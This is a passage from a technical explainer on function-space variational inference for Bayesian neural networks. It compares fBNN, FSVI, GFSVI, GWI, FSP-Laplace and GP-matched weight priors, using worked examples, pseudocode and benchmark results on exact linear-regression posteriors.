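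fBNN therefore samples its context points. Each step uses the inputs of the current mini-batch plus random inputs from a distribution $c$, which covers the region where somebody wants predictions. In most of the experiments $c$ was uniform over a box extending beyond the data by half their range on each side, so training inputs between 0 and 10 gave context points between −5 and 15. On small regression benchmarks each step used 20 training inputs and 5 random ones. For a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that ended in 2003, each step drew 10 random dates between 1958 and 2048, so that the prior also shaped the forecast. The random inputs have no labels and enter only the KL term.

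Sampling replaces the supremum with an average over random sets, which can only understate the divergence. The objective may then exceed the log evidence and is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The guarantee returns if $X$ contains every training input. The likelihood then depends only on $f(X)$, Bayes' theorem applies to this finite list of values, and

$$\mathcal{L}_X(q) = \log p(D) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f(X)) \,\|\, p(f(X) \mid D)\big) \;\le\; \log p(D).$$

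Maximising this objective brings $q$ as close as possible to the true posterior at the context points. If the exact posterior is a GP and $q$ can be any GP, the optimal $q$ equals the exact posterior everywhere, provided that each step also draws at least two random points from a distribution covering the whole input space. Training on mini-batches violates the condition that $X$ contains every training input, and a finite network cannot represent every GP.

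Burt and colleagues used linear regression to show that, with a fixed context set, the KL term constrains the weights only in directions that change the predictions at the context points. In the straight-line example, a single context point at $x = 0$ constrains the intercept $w_1$ but leaves the slope $w_2$ with no prior, so the data alone determine it. The fitted mean is in effect a mixture of maximum likelihood and MAP. Redrawing the context points at every step constrains the weights in more directions. In their tests, this came closer to the true posterior than a fixed set did, although it still overfitted somewhat.

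### Estimating the gradient without a density

Write $\phi$ for the means and standard deviations that training adjusts. A draw from $q$ takes a vector of random noise $\xi$ and computes $f(X) = g_\phi(X, \xi)$. The same $\xi$ applies to all inputs, so each draw is a whole function, and the variation between draws expresses epistemic uncertainty. The gradient of the KL term at a given context set is

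$$\nabla_\phi \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\big(\nabla_\phi f(X)\big)^\top \big(\nabla_f \log q(f(X)) - \nabla_f \log p(f(X))\big)\Big].$$

Lowering the KL divergence thus moves each sampled function towards values that are more probable under the prior and away from values where $q$ already puts a lot of probability. The second effect keeps the samples from collapsing onto one function. Backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a network, handles the factor $\nabla_\phi f(X)$. For a GP prior with mean $\mu$ and kernel matrix $K$, the gradient of the log prior is $-K^{-1}(f(X) - \mu)$. The gradient of $\log q$, known as the score, has no formula.

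fBNN estimates the score with the spectral Stein gradient estimator, which needs only samples. Shi, Sun and Zhu (2018), in *A Spectral Approach to Gradient Estimation for Implicit Distributions*, build it on Stein's identity, which follows from integration by parts. For a random vector $u$ with density $q$ and any suitably smooth function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[h(u)\,\nabla \log q(u) + \nabla h(u)\big] = 0.$$

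The estimator writes the unknown score as a weighted sum of basis functions $\psi_1, \psi_2, \ldots$ that are orthonormal under $q$, meaning that each has an average square of 1 and any two different ones have an average product of 0. Setting $h = \psi_j$ in the identity gives the weight of each basis function, $\beta_j = -\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla \psi_j(u)]$, which is an average over samples. For example, let $u$ be a single number from $\mathcal{N}(0, v)$ and take $\psi_1(u) = u/\sqrt{v}$. The slope of $\psi_1$ is $1/\sqrt{v}$, so its weight is $-1/\sqrt{v}$. Multiplying $\psi_1(u)$ by this weight gives $-u/v$, which is the score of that Gaussian.

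In general the basis functions are the eigenfunctions of a kernel. The Nyström method approximates them by computing the kernel between all pairs of samples and taking the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. The estimator keeps only the leading terms of the sum. Keeping more terms reduces bias but adds noise, and Shi and colleagues found that keeping enough to cover 95% to 99% of the eigenvalue total usually works well. With $T$ sampled functions and $k$ context points, computation grows as $T^3 + T^2 k$.

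The estimator adds an error of its own. On the linear regression benchmark, where the true posterior is known, Burt and colleagues found that using the estimator instead of the exact divergence generally moved the result further from that posterior. The difference was large on two of the data sets, Boston house prices and concrete strength.

### The weight on the KL term

For a mini-batch $B$ and a context set $X$, fBNN maximises

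$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y) \in B} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y \mid f(x))\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f(X)) \,\|\, p(f(X))\big).$$

The first term is an average per example, so $\lambda = 1/N$ would match the ELBO for a training set of $N$ examples. Sun and colleagues used $\lambda = 1/|B|$ instead. They reasoned that a finite context set understates the divergence, so a heavier penalty is needed to control overfitting. With 10,000 examples and batches of 500, the penalty is 20 times as heavy as in the ELBO. If the KL term were exact, this would make the network too uncertain, because the 10,000 examples would have the weight of only 500. Understating the divergence has the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel.

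Two practical details also affect the prior. Kernel matrices are often nearly singular, so fBNN adds a little Gaussian noise to the function values of both the network and the GP, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. In most of the experiments with GP priors, Sun and colleagues also fitted the kernel's parameters to training data first and then kept them fixed, so the prior already reflected the data. One training step looks like this:

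```
fBNN, one training step
1  B    <- mini-batch of labelled examples
2  X    <- inputs of B, plus random inputs drawn from c
3  F    <- T sampled functions, each evaluated at X
4  fit  <- average log-likelihood of the labels in B under F
5  g_q  <- spectral Stein estimate of the gradient of log q at F
6  g_p  <- gradient of log p at F (exact for a GP, estimated otherwise)
7  dKL  <- backpropagate (g_q - g_p) to phi, averaged over F
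8  phi  <- phi + rate * (gradient of fit - lambda * dKL)
```

Because line 6 can estimate the prior's gradient from samples, fBNN also works with priors that have no formula.

### FSVI replaces the estimate with a formula

FSVI avoids estimating the score by making both distributions Gaussian. Let $q(w) = \mathcal{N}(m, S)$, where $m$ holds the mean weights and the diagonal matrix $S$ their variances. FSVI linearises the network about $m$:

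$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; m) + J(x; m)\,(w - m).$$

The Jacobian $J$ holds the derivative of each output with respect to each weight, evaluated at $m$. Gaussian weights then give Gaussian function values at the context points:

$$f(X) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(X; m),\; J S J^\top\big).$$

FSVI does the same for the prior, linearising about the prior's own mean. The divergence between two Gaussians with means $\mu_q, \mu_p$ and covariances $\Sigma_q, \Sigma_p$ at $k$ values has a closed form:

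$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_p^{-1}\Sigma_q\big) + (\mu_q - \mu_p)^\top \Sigma_p^{-1} (\mu_q - \mu_p) - k + \ln\frac{\det \Sigma_p}{\det \Sigma_q}\Big].$$

The Jacobian has one column for every weight, and multiplying it out is expensive for a network with millions of them. FSVI therefore computes the covariance from the last layer only. Write $\beta$ for the last layer's weights and $\alpha$ for all the others. FSVI draws one random setting of the $\alpha$ weights, moves the mean accordingly, and uses

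$$\mathcal{N}\big(f(X; m) + J_\alpha (w_\alpha - m_\alpha),\; J_\beta S_\beta J_\beta^\top\big).$$

For the last layer, the derivatives are the layer's inputs, so they take little computation. With more than one draw of the $\alpha$ weights, the result would be a mixture of Gaussians, and the closed form would no longer hold.

To approximate the supremum, FSVI draws several context sets at each step, computes the divergence for each, and keeps the largest. fBNN instead averages the divergence over random sets. Prediction uses the original, unlinearised network with weights drawn from $q$, and the likelihood term in training also uses the original network.

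```
FSVI, one training step
1  B       <- mini-batch of labelled examples
2  fit     <- log-likelihood of B under the original network, weights drawn from q
3  for each of several context sets X:
4      draw the weights before the last layer once
5      (mu_q, Sigma_q) <- linearised network about the mean of q
6      (mu_p, Sigma_p) <- linearised network about the mean of the prior
7      kl[X]           <- closed-form KL between the two Gaussians
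8  (m, S)  <- gradient step that raises fit - max(kl)
```

The FSVI objective subtracts the entire KL term from the log-likelihood of a single mini-batch. This is the same weighting as $\lambda = 1/|B|$ in fBNN.

### One step by hand

Take a network with one input, two weights and no activation function, $f(x; w) = w_2 w_1 x$, where $w_2$ is the last layer. Let $q$ have means $m = (1, 0.5)$ and standard deviations 0.2 and 0.1. Let the prior have means $(1, 0)$ and standard deviations of 1. There is one context point, $x = 2$.

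The mean output is $0.5 \times 1 \times 2 = 1$. The derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $w_2 x = 1$ and $w_1 x = 2$. Treating both weights analytically would give a variance of $1^2 \times 0.04 + 2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.08$. FSVI instead samples $w_1$ and takes the variance from $w_2$ alone, which is $2^2 \times 0.01 = 0.04$. If the sample is $w_1 = 1.1$, the mean output rises by $1 \times 0.1$, so $q$ at the context point is $\mathcal{N}(1.1, 0.04)$.

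At the prior's mean, the derivatives are 0 and 2, so the prior becomes $\mathcal{N}(0, 4)$. The divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\frac{0.04}{4} + \frac{1.1^2}{4} - 1 + \ln\frac{4}{0.04}\Big] \approx 1.96.$$

The derivative of the divergence with respect to the standard deviation $s$ of $w_2$ is $s - 1/s$, or $-9.9$ at $s = 0.1$. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.005 raises $s$ to about 0.15, which increases the output's variance to 0.09 and lowers the divergence to 1.56. The step makes the network less certain at $x = 2$ without using a label there. If $x = 2$ were also a training input, the likelihood term would reduce the variance again.

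### What each approximation in FSVI does

Linearisation is accurate when the weights vary little and becomes less accurate as they vary more. In the example, the exact variance of the output under $q$ is 0.0816, close to the linearised 0.08, but under the prior it is 8, twice the linearised value of 4. Rudner and colleagues state this limitation, which matters because they choose priors with high variance. Accuracy also depends on the point of linearisation. If both weights in the example had a prior mean of zero, both derivatives would be zero and the linearised prior would have zero variance, although the exact variance would be 4.

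Drawing the weights of the earlier layers only once removes their contribution to the variance. In the example, the divergence averages 1.94 over many draws of $w_1$, against 1.59 when both weights are treated analytically. In general, the average divergence of the separate draws is never smaller than the divergence of their mixture, because the KL divergence is convex. The bias shrinks as the variances of the earlier layers shrink.

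Taking the maximum over a few sampled sets has the opposite effect, since it can only underestimate the supremum over all sets. Rudner and colleagues call this estimator crude but argue that it still pushes the network to match the prior at the context points. As with fBNN, some errors make the penalty too heavy and others make it too light, so the size of the KL term is a poor indicator of how close $q$ is to the true posterior.

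Another problem is that the KL term controls the linearised network, but the predictions come from the original one, and nothing in the objective penalises a difference between them. The linearised Laplace approximation instead predicts with the linearised network. In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, Cinquin and Bamler (2024) also use the linearised network in the likelihood term of their method, and report that this made training more stable.

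### Choosing the prior and the context points

The FSVI prior over functions is the pushforward of a Gaussian prior on the weights. Using the same architecture for $q$ and the prior keeps the function-space divergence finite, because it cannot exceed the weight-space divergence. This guarantee does not fully carry over to the approximation, because linearising the network about a different mean for each distribution gives them different maps from weights to functions. Cinquin and Bamler report that numerical errors can also give the two distributions different supports and destabilise training, which is why FSVI adds a small constant to the covariances.

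They also object that with a pushforward prior the modeller still has to express prior beliefs through weights, which is the difficulty function-space inference was meant to remove. Rudner and colleagues want a simpler property than smoothness or periodicity, so they choose the weight prior to give the outputs high variance at the context points. In a classifier, networks drawn from this prior give very different scores to the same image, so their averaged prediction is uncertain. The labels override the prior at training inputs but not at other context points, so the network learns to stay uncertain at those points. If the functions are smooth, the uncertainty also extends to nearby inputs.

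Rudner and colleagues set the prior variance by trial on a held-out tenth of the training set, choosing the value with the highest log-likelihood. They chose the number and source of the context points in the same way. They describe the source as a modelling choice that depends on the problem, and it varied widely between their experiments:

| Training data | Context points in FSVI |
|---|---|
| Toy regression with one input | Uniform between −10 and 10 |
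| Two Moons, two interleaved crescents of points in a plane | Uniform over the square from −10 to 10 |
| Other regression tasks | Uniform between the lowest and highest training values |
| FashionMNIST, greyscale photographs of clothing | Half from the mini-batch and half plain single-shade images, or images from KMNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain single-colour images, or images from CIFAR-100 |

The program makes a plain image by filling each colour channel with a single pixel value picked at random from the training images, which requires no outside data. KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) both add real images, without labels, that MFVI and an ordinary deep ensemble never see.

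For regression, the two algorithms differ in where they apply the prior. The fBNN box extends beyond the data, so the KL term also shapes predictions outside the training range. FSVI's default box stops at the edge of the data, so uncertainty beyond it depends on how the network extrapolates.

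## How can a Gaussian process prior be placed on a neural network?

fBNN lets the modeller state a prior as a GP, and FSVI keeps the KL divergence finite, but neither method does both. FSVI gets its finite divergence by taking the prior from the network's own weights. fBNN accepts any GP, but with the usual kernels the divergence it sets out to estimate is infinite. Some researchers have responded by changing the divergence. Others restrict the GP to functions that the network can compute, or look for a prior over weights whose functions resemble draws from a GP.

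### Why the divergence is infinite

Burt and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between a network with random weights and a non-degenerate GP is infinite in both directions. A GP is non-degenerate if there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs at which its values have a full-rank covariance matrix, which is true of the common kernels. The proof also assumes that small changes in the weights cause proportionately small changes in the output, as they do in ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks.

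The reason is a mismatch of dimensions. The outputs of a network with $k$ weights at $k+1$ inputs form a point in a space of $k+1$ dimensions, but only $k$ numbers can vary, so the reachable points have zero volume, like a surface in three-dimensional space. The network puts probability 1 on this set, and the GP puts probability 0 on it. For the straight line $f(x) = w_1 + w_2 x$, three inputs are enough to show this, because every line satisfies $f(0) - 2f(1) + f(2) = 0$. Under a GP whose covariance matrix has full rank at those inputs, the same combination is a Gaussian variable with positive variance, so it equals exactly zero with probability 0.

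Two Gaussians in a plane show how the divergence grows as one of them flattens. Let $p = \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ stand for the GP and $q = \mathcal{N}(0, \mathrm{diag}(1, v))$ for the network. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v - 1 - \ln v).$$

The divergence is 1.8 nats for $v = 0.01$ and 6.4 nats for $v = 0.000001$. Each further hundredfold cut in $v$ adds about 2.3 nats, so the divergence has no upper limit. The reverse divergence rises much faster, from 47 nats to about 500,000 for the same two values.

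The problem also arises between two networks. With a one-dimensional input, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons computes a function made of exactly $k+1$ straight pieces, with probability 1. Networks with 50 and 51 neurons therefore give 51 and 52 pieces, so each puts probability 1 on functions to which the other gives probability 0. Burt and colleagues prove that the divergence is infinite for any two different widths and conjecture that the same is true of most mismatched architectures.

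Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, such as the total variation or Hellinger distance, does not help. Every f-divergence takes its largest possible value for every choice of $q$, so the objective cannot rank a good approximation above a bad one. A network may still approximate a GP well. Sums of finitely many random waves, for example, approximate common GPs well even though their KL divergence from those GPs is also infinite. An infinite divergence means that exact evaluations of a function at enough inputs would reveal which distribution it came from, even if the two distributions give almost the same predictions.

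Cinquin and Bamler give a shorter proof for the linearised network, using the Feldman–Hájek theorem. By this theorem, two Gaussian distributions over functions either assign probability zero to the same events or put all their probability on disjoint sets of functions. The divergence can be finite only in the first case. It can be infinite even without a mismatch in dimensions. If one GP has twice the variance of another and the same kernel otherwise, each additional input adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 1 - \ln 2) \approx 0.15$ nats to the divergence, which reaches 15 nats at 100 inputs, 153 at 1,000 and infinity over the whole input space.

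### How the fault shows up in training

fBNN can be trained because its objective compares the two distributions only at a finite set of context points, so the infinite KL divergence never appears in it. The proof that the divergence is infinite requires more inputs than the network has weights, but a training step for a network with a million weights may use only a few hundred context points. Burt and colleagues note that the finite-set objective may be finite where the true one is not.

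The fault still matters, because the finite estimate does not converge to a finite value as context points are added. In the example of the two GPs, using ten times as many context points makes the penalty ten times as large, even though the distributions are unchanged. The number of context points therefore affects how strongly the prior is weighted against the data, which should be a modelling choice.

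The second symptom is numerical trouble. Cinquin and Bamler attribute fBNN's need for added white noise to the infinite divergence, but the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. FSVI needs similar noise, called jitter, although its divergence is finite in exact arithmetic. Burt and colleagues also needed jitter in linear regression, where the true divergence is finite. In a toy regression, fBNN needed about 100 context points, while Cinquin and Bamler's own method gave a reasonable posterior with 10. This comparison does not isolate the infinite divergence as the cause, because fBNN also estimates its gradients from samples.

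### Making the divergence finite

Cinquin and Bamler's method, GFSVI, keeps the GP prior and the linearised network but replaces the KL divergence with a regularised version that Minh Ha Quang had defined. It treats both distributions as Gaussian measures, which extend the Gaussian distribution to a space of functions. A mean function $m$ and a covariance operator $C$, the counterpart of a covariance matrix, describe each measure. A GP qualifies if its mean function is square-integrable and its variance, averaged over the input region, is finite. With $\gamma > 0$, the regularised divergence is

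$$\mathrm{KL}^\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big\langle m_q - m_p,\, C_{p,\gamma}^{-1}(m_q - m_p)\big\rangle + \mathrm{tr}\big(C_{p,\gamma}^{-1} C_{q,\gamma} - I\big) - \ln\det\big(C_{p,\gamma}^{-1} C_{q,\gamma}\big)\Big], \qquad C_{\cdot,\gamma} = C_\cdot + \gamma I.$$

This is the usual formula for two Gaussians with $\gamma$ added to every variance (in infinitely many dimensions, the trace and determinant need suitably extended definitions). In the plane example with $v = 0$, the ordinary divergence is infinite. Adding $\gamma = 0.1$ turns the variances in the flat direction into 0.1 and 1.1, and the divergence becomes 0.74. The same idea works for functions because the variances of a qualifying GP in successive directions have a finite sum, so they must shrink towards zero. In directions where they are far below $\gamma$, the two distributions are almost identical once $\gamma$ is added,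 so those directions add almost nothing to the divergence.

GFSVI estimates this quantity from the function values at $M$ context points. It adds $\gamma M$ to the diagonal of both covariance matrices, because the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix grow in proportion to the number of points. The white noise in fBNN has a similar effect, but its variance does not grow with $M$. A noise variance of 0.01 corresponds to $\gamma = 0.0001$ at 100 points and to $\gamma = 0.000001$ at 10,000, so the penalty still grows without limit as points are added.

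```
GFSVI, one training step
1  B            <- mini-batch of labelled examples
2  fit          <- (N/|B|) * expected log-likelihood of B, linearised network
3  X            <- M context points drawn from a distribution rho
4  (mu_q, S_q)  <- f(X; m)  and  J S J^T + gamma*M*I
5  (mu_p, S_p)  <- GP mean at X  and  K(X, X) + gamma*M*I
6  kl           <- closed-form KL between the two Gaussians
7  (m, S)       <- gradient step that raises fit - kl
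```

Line 2 scales the mini-batch up to the full training set, so the penalty has the same weight relative to the data as in an ordinary ELBO. fBNN and FSVI weight the penalty more heavily.

As $M$ grows, the estimate converges to the regularised divergence with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. However, the constant in this error bound grows like $1/\gamma^3$. Cinquin and Bamler set $\gamma = 10^{-10}$, which makes the constant around $10^{30}$, so the bound is useless for any number of points a computer can handle. They acknowledge that it may greatly overestimate the error, and in their measurements the estimate converged quickly except for very rough kernels with very small $\gamma$. Rougher priors also needed more context points. On a toy problem, ten were enough to reproduce a smooth prior, while a jagged one (the Matérn-1/2 kernel) needed about 100.

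The value of $\gamma$ also changes the strength of the prior. In the plane example with $v = 0$, the divergence is 11 nats for $\gamma = 10^{-10}$ and 0.1 nats for $\gamma = 1$. Cinquin and Bamler recommend a value just large enough to avoid numerical errors. They report that results hardly changed over a wide range of values, but $\gamma$ is still effectively part of the model.

The guarantee also requires the distribution of context points to cover the whole input region. This is easy with a few numerical features. For images of 784 pixels, GFSVI used 20 to 25 context points per step. Some runs drew them from a fixed collection of handwritten characters, which cannot cover the space of possible images, so the prior acted only around images like those.

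The network limits which priors GFSVI can express. On toy problems, small ReLU networks underfitted when the prior was smooth, and their uncertainty collapsed when it was rough. Small tanh networks worked with most standard kernels.

### Giving up the KL divergence

Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, had earlier dropped the KL divergence altogether. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the distributions do not overlap. For two Gaussian measures,

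$$W_2^2 = \|m_p - m_q\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(C_p) + \mathrm{tr}(C_q) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(C_p^{1/2} C_q C_p^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big].$$

In the plane example this equals $(1 - \sqrt{v})^2$, which is 0.81 for $v = 0.01$ and exactly 1 for $v = 0$.

Gaussian Wasserstein inference (GWI), the method of Wild and colleagues, uses an ordinary network as the posterior mean and takes the covariance from a sparse GP, which summarises the data through a small set of representative inputs. The weights have no distribution, so the model is not a BNN in the usual sense. Far from the representative inputs, the variance returns to the prior variance by construction. GWI penalises the distance between the posterior and the prior but estimates it only at training inputs, so the penalty does not pull the network's mean back towards the prior elsewhere. For example, when Cinquin and Bamler gave GWI a periodic prior,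 its uncertainty was periodic but its mean was not.

Both GFSVI and GWI rely on generalised variational inference, which treats the ELBO as a fit to the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, and allows penalties other than the KL divergence. With another penalty, training no longer finds the member of the chosen family that is closest to the true posterior in KL divergence. Wild and colleagues concede that a "true Bayesian" is committed to the KL divergence. A good score for either method is therefore weaker evidence that it approximates the posterior well, which only a comparison with an exact reference can show.

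### A Laplace approximation with a GP prior

*FSP-LAPLACE* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) trains a single network under a penalty derived from the GP, then puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on their trained values. This avoids comparing two distributions over functions.

The second step builds on the linearised Laplace approximation. The Hessian in the plain version may not give a valid covariance. Linearising the network around the trained weights $w^*$ removes the network's own second derivatives from it, and the precision (inverse covariance) of the weights becomes

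$$\Lambda = \Lambda_{\text{prior}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i)^\top H_i\, J(x_i).$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, as in FSVI, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output at example $i$. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ it is $1/\sigma^2$. The prediction also uses the linearised network, which gives a Gaussian over the output at a new input:

$$f(x_*) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(x_*; w^*),\; J(x_*)\,\Lambda^{-1} J(x_*)^\top\big).$$

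The Gaussian's mean is the trained network's output, so adding uncertainty does not change that output. For classification, one can draw scores from the Gaussian, convert each draw into probabilities and average them.

The one-weight model $f(x) = wx$, with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.1 and one observation at $x = 1$, has posterior precision $\Lambda = 1 + 10 = 11$ and output variance $x_*^2/11$. This variance is 0.09 at the observation and 0.82 at $x_* = 3$. It is zero at $x_* = 0$, even though there is no observation there, because every line in the model passes through the origin. In a neural network, the uncertainty depends on the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. These derivatives result from training, and a Gaussian weight prior gives the modeller little control over them.

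FSP-Laplace brings the GP into both steps. Training with an ordinary weight prior looks for the peak of the posterior density, but a distribution over functions has no density and hence no peak in the usual sense. Cinquin and colleagues use a weak mode instead. This is a function $f^*$ such that, for any other function, a small enough ball around that function is no more probable than an equal ball around $f^*$, in the limit as the balls shrink. An existing theorem says that a function is a weak mode of the GP posterior if it minimises

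$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid f(x_i)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|f - \mu\|_k^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the prior mean and $\|\cdot\|_k$ is the kernel norm, which is large for functions that the kernel makes implausible. FSP-Laplace minimises this expression over the functions the network can compute. Cinquin and colleagues justify the restriction by a limiting argument, but they only conjecture that the result is a weak mode of the restricted posterior.

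The exact norm of a network usually has no formula, so training estimates it at a set $C$ of context points:

$$\|f - \mu\|_k^2 \approx \big(f(C) - \mu(C)\big)^\top K(C, C)^{-1} \big(f(C) - \mu(C)\big).$$

Suppose $\mu = 0$, the prior variance is 1 and two nearby context points have a prior correlation of 0.9. The penalty is 0.53 if the network outputs 1 at both points, but 10 if it outputs 1 and −1, because nearby values are likely to be similar under the prior. The estimated norm is the smallest of any function passing through these values, so it never exceeds the true norm. A function can vary wildly between the context points without increasing the penalty, which is why training draws new points at every step.

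The derivation assumes that the network's functions have a finite norm, but this can fail. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the most common smooth choice, every function of finite norm is infinitely differentiable. A ReLU network has kinks, so its true norm is infinite. As in fBNN, the problem is hard to see because the norm computed on a finite context set is still finite.

After training, FSP-Laplace linearises the network and sets $\Lambda_{\text{prior}} = J(C)^\top K(C, C)^{-1} J(C)$, this time with a large set of context points, since it computes the matrix only once. Without linearisation the approximation could fail, because changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged also leave the penalty unchanged, so the implied distribution over weights may not have a finite integral. The linearised version ignores the directions in which the penalty is flat. In effect, it projects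 the GP onto the functions that the Jacobian can express and discards the rest of the prior.

Directions with almost no curvature are still a problem, because inverting their tiny eigenvalues gives enormous variances. Cinquin and colleagues drop the smallest eigenvalues until the posterior variance at each context point is no larger than the prior variance. This rule is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise, where data can only reduce the variance, and a heuristic for other models. With a periodic kernel, the fitted functions repeated only in the region covered by the context points.

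### Weight priors that imitate a GP

Another option is to keep inference in weight space and change the prior there. The KL divergence between distributions over weights is finite in the usual cases, and sampling methods such as HMC do not need a divergence. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) tune the parameters $\psi$ of a weight prior until the functions it induces resemble draws from a chosen GP. They do this because a standard Gaussian prior on the weights of a tanh network gives functions that flatten into horizontal lines as the network gets deeper, and few people would choose that as a prior belief.

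They minimise a Wasserstein distance between function values at a set $X$ of context points, in a form that needs only samples:

$$\min_\psi\; \max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{GP}}\big[\phi(f(X))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{network}, \psi}\big[\phi(f(X))\big].$$

The function $\phi$ is a second, small network whose output can change no faster than its input. It learns to give high values to GP draws and low values to draws from the Bayesian neural network, and the gap between the two averages estimates the distance. The algorithm trains $\phi$ for several steps and then moves $\psi$ one step to reduce the gap. It uses no labels, and its context points are training inputs together with random points from the input region.

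Tran and colleagues try three kinds of weight prior. The simplest has one variance for the weights and one for the biases of each layer. The second makes those variances random, and the third passes Gaussian weights through a learned sequence of transformations called a normalising flow. The flow matched the GP closely in a one-dimensional example, but its parameter count grows with the number of weights, so they used it only for fully connected networks. The other two need only a few parameters per layer and extend to deep image classifiers.

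After this stage the weight prior stays fixed, and a mini-batch version of HMC samples the posterior. On a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data, standard priors gave overconfident predictions in the gap, while the tuned priors kept the scale and smoothness of the GP. The target function was a draw from a GP, which favours a GP-like prior. Running the same sampler with both priors is still useful, because any difference in the predictions then comes from the prior.

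Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, skip the tuning stage and write down a weight prior directly. Mercer's theorem expresses a kernel through eigenfunctions $\phi_n$, which act as basic shapes, and eigenvalues $\lambda_n$, which give the prior variance of each shape. Their prior is

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{n} \frac{\langle f_w, \phi_n\rangle^2}{\lambda_n}\Big),$$

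where $\langle f_w, \phi_n\rangle$ is the integral of the network's function times the shape, so it measures how much of that shape the function contains. The sum is the squared kernel norm, so this is the penalty of FSP-Laplace with a zero mean, turned into a distribution over weights. It scores each weight setting by the plausibility of its function, but it does not correct for the number of settings that give the same function, and the match with the GP is therefore approximate. The warning by Cinquin and colleagues about distributions with no finite total applies here too, since nothing else in the formula restrains the weights.

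Sampling requires only a random estimate of the log-prior's gradient. At each step, the sampler picks a few shapes and estimates their integrals from random inputs. It uses two independent batches of inputs for the two factors of the square, because squaring one noisy estimate gives a result that is too large on average.

Small eigenvalues cause the same difficulty as before, since $1/\lambda_n$ grows without limit. Alberts and Bilionis therefore keep only a fixed number of terms in the sum, which replaces the chosen GP with one that has finitely many shapes. Their method also requires the eigenfunctions. For the squared-exponential kernel, the computation became unstable after roughly 100 terms, too few for a good approximation, so they suggest designing a kernel directly from chosen shapes and variances. The computation needed to evaluate the prior grows in proportion to the number of weights,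 but the sampler moves slowly. Their compute estimates assume 1,000 to 10,000 steps for each independent sample, with networks of at most 2,500 weights.

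## Does it help on small problems where the answer can be checked?

For a small enough problem, researchers can compute the exact posterior and measure how far each method's approximation is from it. Most published tests instead score predictions on held-out examples, which is weaker evidence about the quality of the inference. On these scores, function-space methods usually beat MFVI on small data sets, but they do not reliably beat a Laplace approximation, a single ordinary network or a plain GP. The main comparisons do not include deep ensembles.

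### A linear model with a known posterior

Burt and colleagues built a benchmark around Bayesian linear regression. The model is

$$y = \theta^\top \phi(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \theta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\phi(x)$ turns the input into a fixed list of $k$ features and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The exact posterior is Gaussian and has a formula. Each function comes from only one weight setting, so the KL divergence from the prior is the same in function space as in weight space. A function-space method that computed it correctly would give the same answer as weight-space inference, so any distance from that answer comes from the method's shortcuts.

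The benchmark compares four algorithms, which differ only in the KL term of the objective:

| Algorithm | KL term |
|---|---|
| Exact | The true divergence |
| FixedA | The divergence at one random set of context points, which stays the same throughout training |
| RandA | The divergence at a new random set of context points in each step |
| SSGE | As in RandA, but with the spectral Stein estimator instead of the formula |

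SSGE is the closest to fBNN. Burt and colleagues ran each algorithm with both a full-covariance Gaussian family, which contains the exact posterior, and independent Gaussians.

Their toy problem has 20 bell-shaped features and 40 noisy observations in two clusters. Each context set holds ten points, half of them training inputs and half random points from the range of the data, so it can constrain at most ten of the 20 directions in weight space. All three approximate algorithms were prone to overfitting.

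Fitting a straight line to two observations shows how this happens. Let $f(x) = w_1 + w_2 x$, with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ on each weight and a noise variance of 1. The observations are $y = 2$ at $x = 1$ and $y = -2$ at $x = -1$. The exact posterior for the slope has mean 1.33 and variance 0.33. A single fixed context point at $x = 0$ leaves the slope without a prior, so its fitted mean is the maximum likelihood value, 2, which is 50% larger than the exact posterior mean. Nothing keeps the slope's variance from shrinking, so the fitted variance is 0.

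For a more realistic test, Burt and colleagues fitted a sparse GP to each of eight standard regression data sets from the UCI repository, which most papers in this field use. They extracted 100 features from each GP and used those as $\phi$. The main runs used 80 context points per step and 20 random seeds. RandA came closest to the exact posterior, ahead of SSGE, which has extra estimation error. All three approximate algorithms overfitted to some degree.

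The benchmark differs from fBNN in two ways that probably increase the overfitting. It puts less weight on the KL term, and its context sets do not always include the current mini-batch. On the other hand, its 80 points are nearly enough to determine 100 weights, while a neural network may have a hundred times as many weights as context points, so the divergence could be understated even more there.

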